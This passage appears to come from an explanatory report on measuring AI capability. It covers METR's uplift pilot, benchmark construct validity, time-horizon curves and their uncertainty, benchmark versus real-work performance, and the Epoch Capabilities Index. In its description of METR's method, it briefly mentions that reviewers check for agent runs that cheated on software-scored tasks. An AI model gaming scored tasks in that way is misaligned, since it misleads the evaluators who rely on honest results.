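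An experiment that gives everyone AI avoids this problem. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of working time to make the same model fine-tuning program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

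This measure resembles the compute-equivalent gain but uses hours of human work instead of compute. It gives the newer model's advantage in a unit that employers can use, unlike a difference in benchmark scores. But the pilot covered only one task, which had a numerical target, so the speed-up could be quite different for work whose quality is hard to measure. The pilot also cannot show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

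### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Even an accurate test can measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures the ability it claims to measure. In *Measuring What Matters*, a 2025 review, Bean, Kearns and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences.

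Many of the benchmarks were meant to measure something broad, such as reasoning or safety, but lacked a clear or widely accepted definition of it. Some measured another ability along with the intended one. For example, a logic puzzle may require an answer in a complicated format, so a model that solves the puzzle but gets the format wrong appears worse at logic than it is.

The same problem explains most of the early gap between Mamba-2 and the transformer on the usual version of MMLU, which requires models to answer with a letter.

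Bean and colleagues also found that only about 16 per cent of the benchmarks included statistical tests for comparing models. Without such a test, readers can mistake chance for progress. Suppose two models, both with a true accuracy of 90 per cent, each answer a separate random sample of 500 questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.9 points, so a two-point lead would not be unusual. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it.

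### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures AI ability as a length of time instead of a percentage score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to express AI abilities in human terms. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher.

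METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. If it has no reliable times for a task, it uses an estimate.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and software scores the results. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent cheated.
3. METR fits a curve for the chance of success as a function of the human time and finds where it crosses 50 per cent.

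The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the horizon, and β sets how fast success falls with length. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks.

Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent's horizon is not the time it spends working. Nor does the agent have an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who gave it the same kind of task every day might therefore see it succeed every time or never.

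Unlike a percentage, a horizon has no maximum, so it can keep growing after a model has mastered most of the tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR can measure a model's horizon accurately only if it has enough tasks that are too long for the model. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). A revision in January increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of eight-hour tasks from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the others (METR, 2026). Timing people on longer tasks becomes very expensive, because each attempt at a 27-hour task would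 take a skilled professional more than three working days, and many attempts fail.

Before the November update, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), cites an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. With a range that wide, METR could not tell a modest improvement on the previous model from an enormous one.

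The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human times, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But counting people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate could be wrong too if METR used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

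The measure also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. This is a reasonable approximation for models of similar design, but it could fail for a new architecture. A person can find a number in a one-page phone book in under a minute, but Mamba-2 often failed at this, even though it matched a transformer on many other tests. A single horizon would average such a weakness with results on other tasks.

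### From test tasks to real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share METR's graph of time horizons to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR rejects that reading. Unlike most jobs, its tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that software can score. The people whose times served as the baseline were also new to the tasks, and an employee who knows a project may work much faster.

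The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check an answer, which also makes a task easy to use in a benchmark. Benchmarks may therefore contain too many of the tasks on which models improve fastest. However, Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

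OpenAI's *Research acceleration* uses internal data to estimate that by October 2026 the company's agents could complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35 per cent. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

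These rates imply that OpenAI's agents had a 50 per cent horizon of roughly two to four hours on the company's own research, compared with up to 27 hours for the best public models on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam puts horizons at an 80 per cent success rate at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He calculates that estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

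The real discrepancy is probably smaller than those factors suggest. Naam notes that an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. If that full factor applied here, the task would count as ten times longer on METR's scale, leaving only a three- to fourfold difference. His benchmark figures are also projections from a general index of ability, not direct measurements of those horizons. Even a threefold difference would matter, though, to anyone planning to give an agent a day's work.

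*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its index of ability. A model can fall short of this demanding standard and still be useful, for example by writing a first draft that an employee corrects.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

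That index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI introduced the underlying method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* in 2025. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

S = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Epoch AI fits all the values together so that the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models can then receive comparable ratings without being run on the same tests, as long as results from other models connect those tests. For example, if one model was run on an easy test and another on a hard one, the scores of a third model run on both show how the two tests compare.

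Under this formula, equal gains on the capability index can also produce very unequal gains in benchmark score. Suppose α is 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and one more unit of capability raises its score to 73. If the model is already three units above the difficulty, one more unit raises its score only from 95 to 98.

This correction for ceilings depends on the curve being right. The formula assumes that a sufficiently capable model would score 100 per cent, so if wrong answers in the key keep models from scoring above 95, the index may understate their ability. The size of a step also depends on the chosen curve, because benchmark scores alone show which model did better, but not how much more capable it is.

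A bigger assumption is that one number can describe a model, so that a model good at one kind of work is equally good at others. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows a case where this is false.

| Model | Overall ECI | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | – | – |

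Astra has the higher overall rating, but someone choosing a model for programming might prefer Fable 5.1. The ratings also depend on which benchmarks go into the index. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a different set of tests, Fable 5.1 scores higher than Astra, 65.7 to 61.2, according to OpenAI's own page.

The two indices, both averages over many tests, also give different impressions of how much Astra improved on Sol. The Intelligence Index barely changed, while the ECI rose by 4 points. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to a doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. If the rule still held for these models, Astra could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as Sol could.

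Combined indices also can't measure abilities that their benchmarks don't test. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found a clear acceleration on the ECI and three other measures around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It warned that the speed-up might not extend to work that is harder to check than programming and mathematics. Adding more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not show whether that harder-to-check work had sped up too.

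### What these comparisons leave unknown about architecture

These studies give more reason to doubt high scores than to doubt small differences. Maintainers rejected much of the code that had passed its tests, and agents did worse on OpenAI's own research than METR's tasks would suggest. But a test that exaggerates the abilities of two models does not necessarily exaggerate the difference between them, and ExploitBench understated that difference.

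A small gap between two models' scores can understate or overstate the difference between them, depending on the test. When both models score near the maximum, a two-point gap may correspond to a much larger difference in reliability. The same gap may mean nothing if the test has few questions or resembles one model's training data more closely than the other's. The score alone does not show which situation applies, so a researcher would need to find out before treating a small lead as a sign of something larger.

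Almost all of these comparisons are also between finished systems. Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 may differ in architecture, but they also differ in data, training and probably size, so the 1.8-fold speed-up in METR's pilot can't be attributed to architecture alone. The same is true of Astra's improvement on recent software flaws.

METR's design could isolate the effect of architecture if participants worked with two models that had the same data, compute and post-training and differed only in architecture. Waleffe and colleagues trained pairs of models that come close to this, but evaluated them only with automated tests. Nobody seems to have measured how much work people finish with each model in such a pair.
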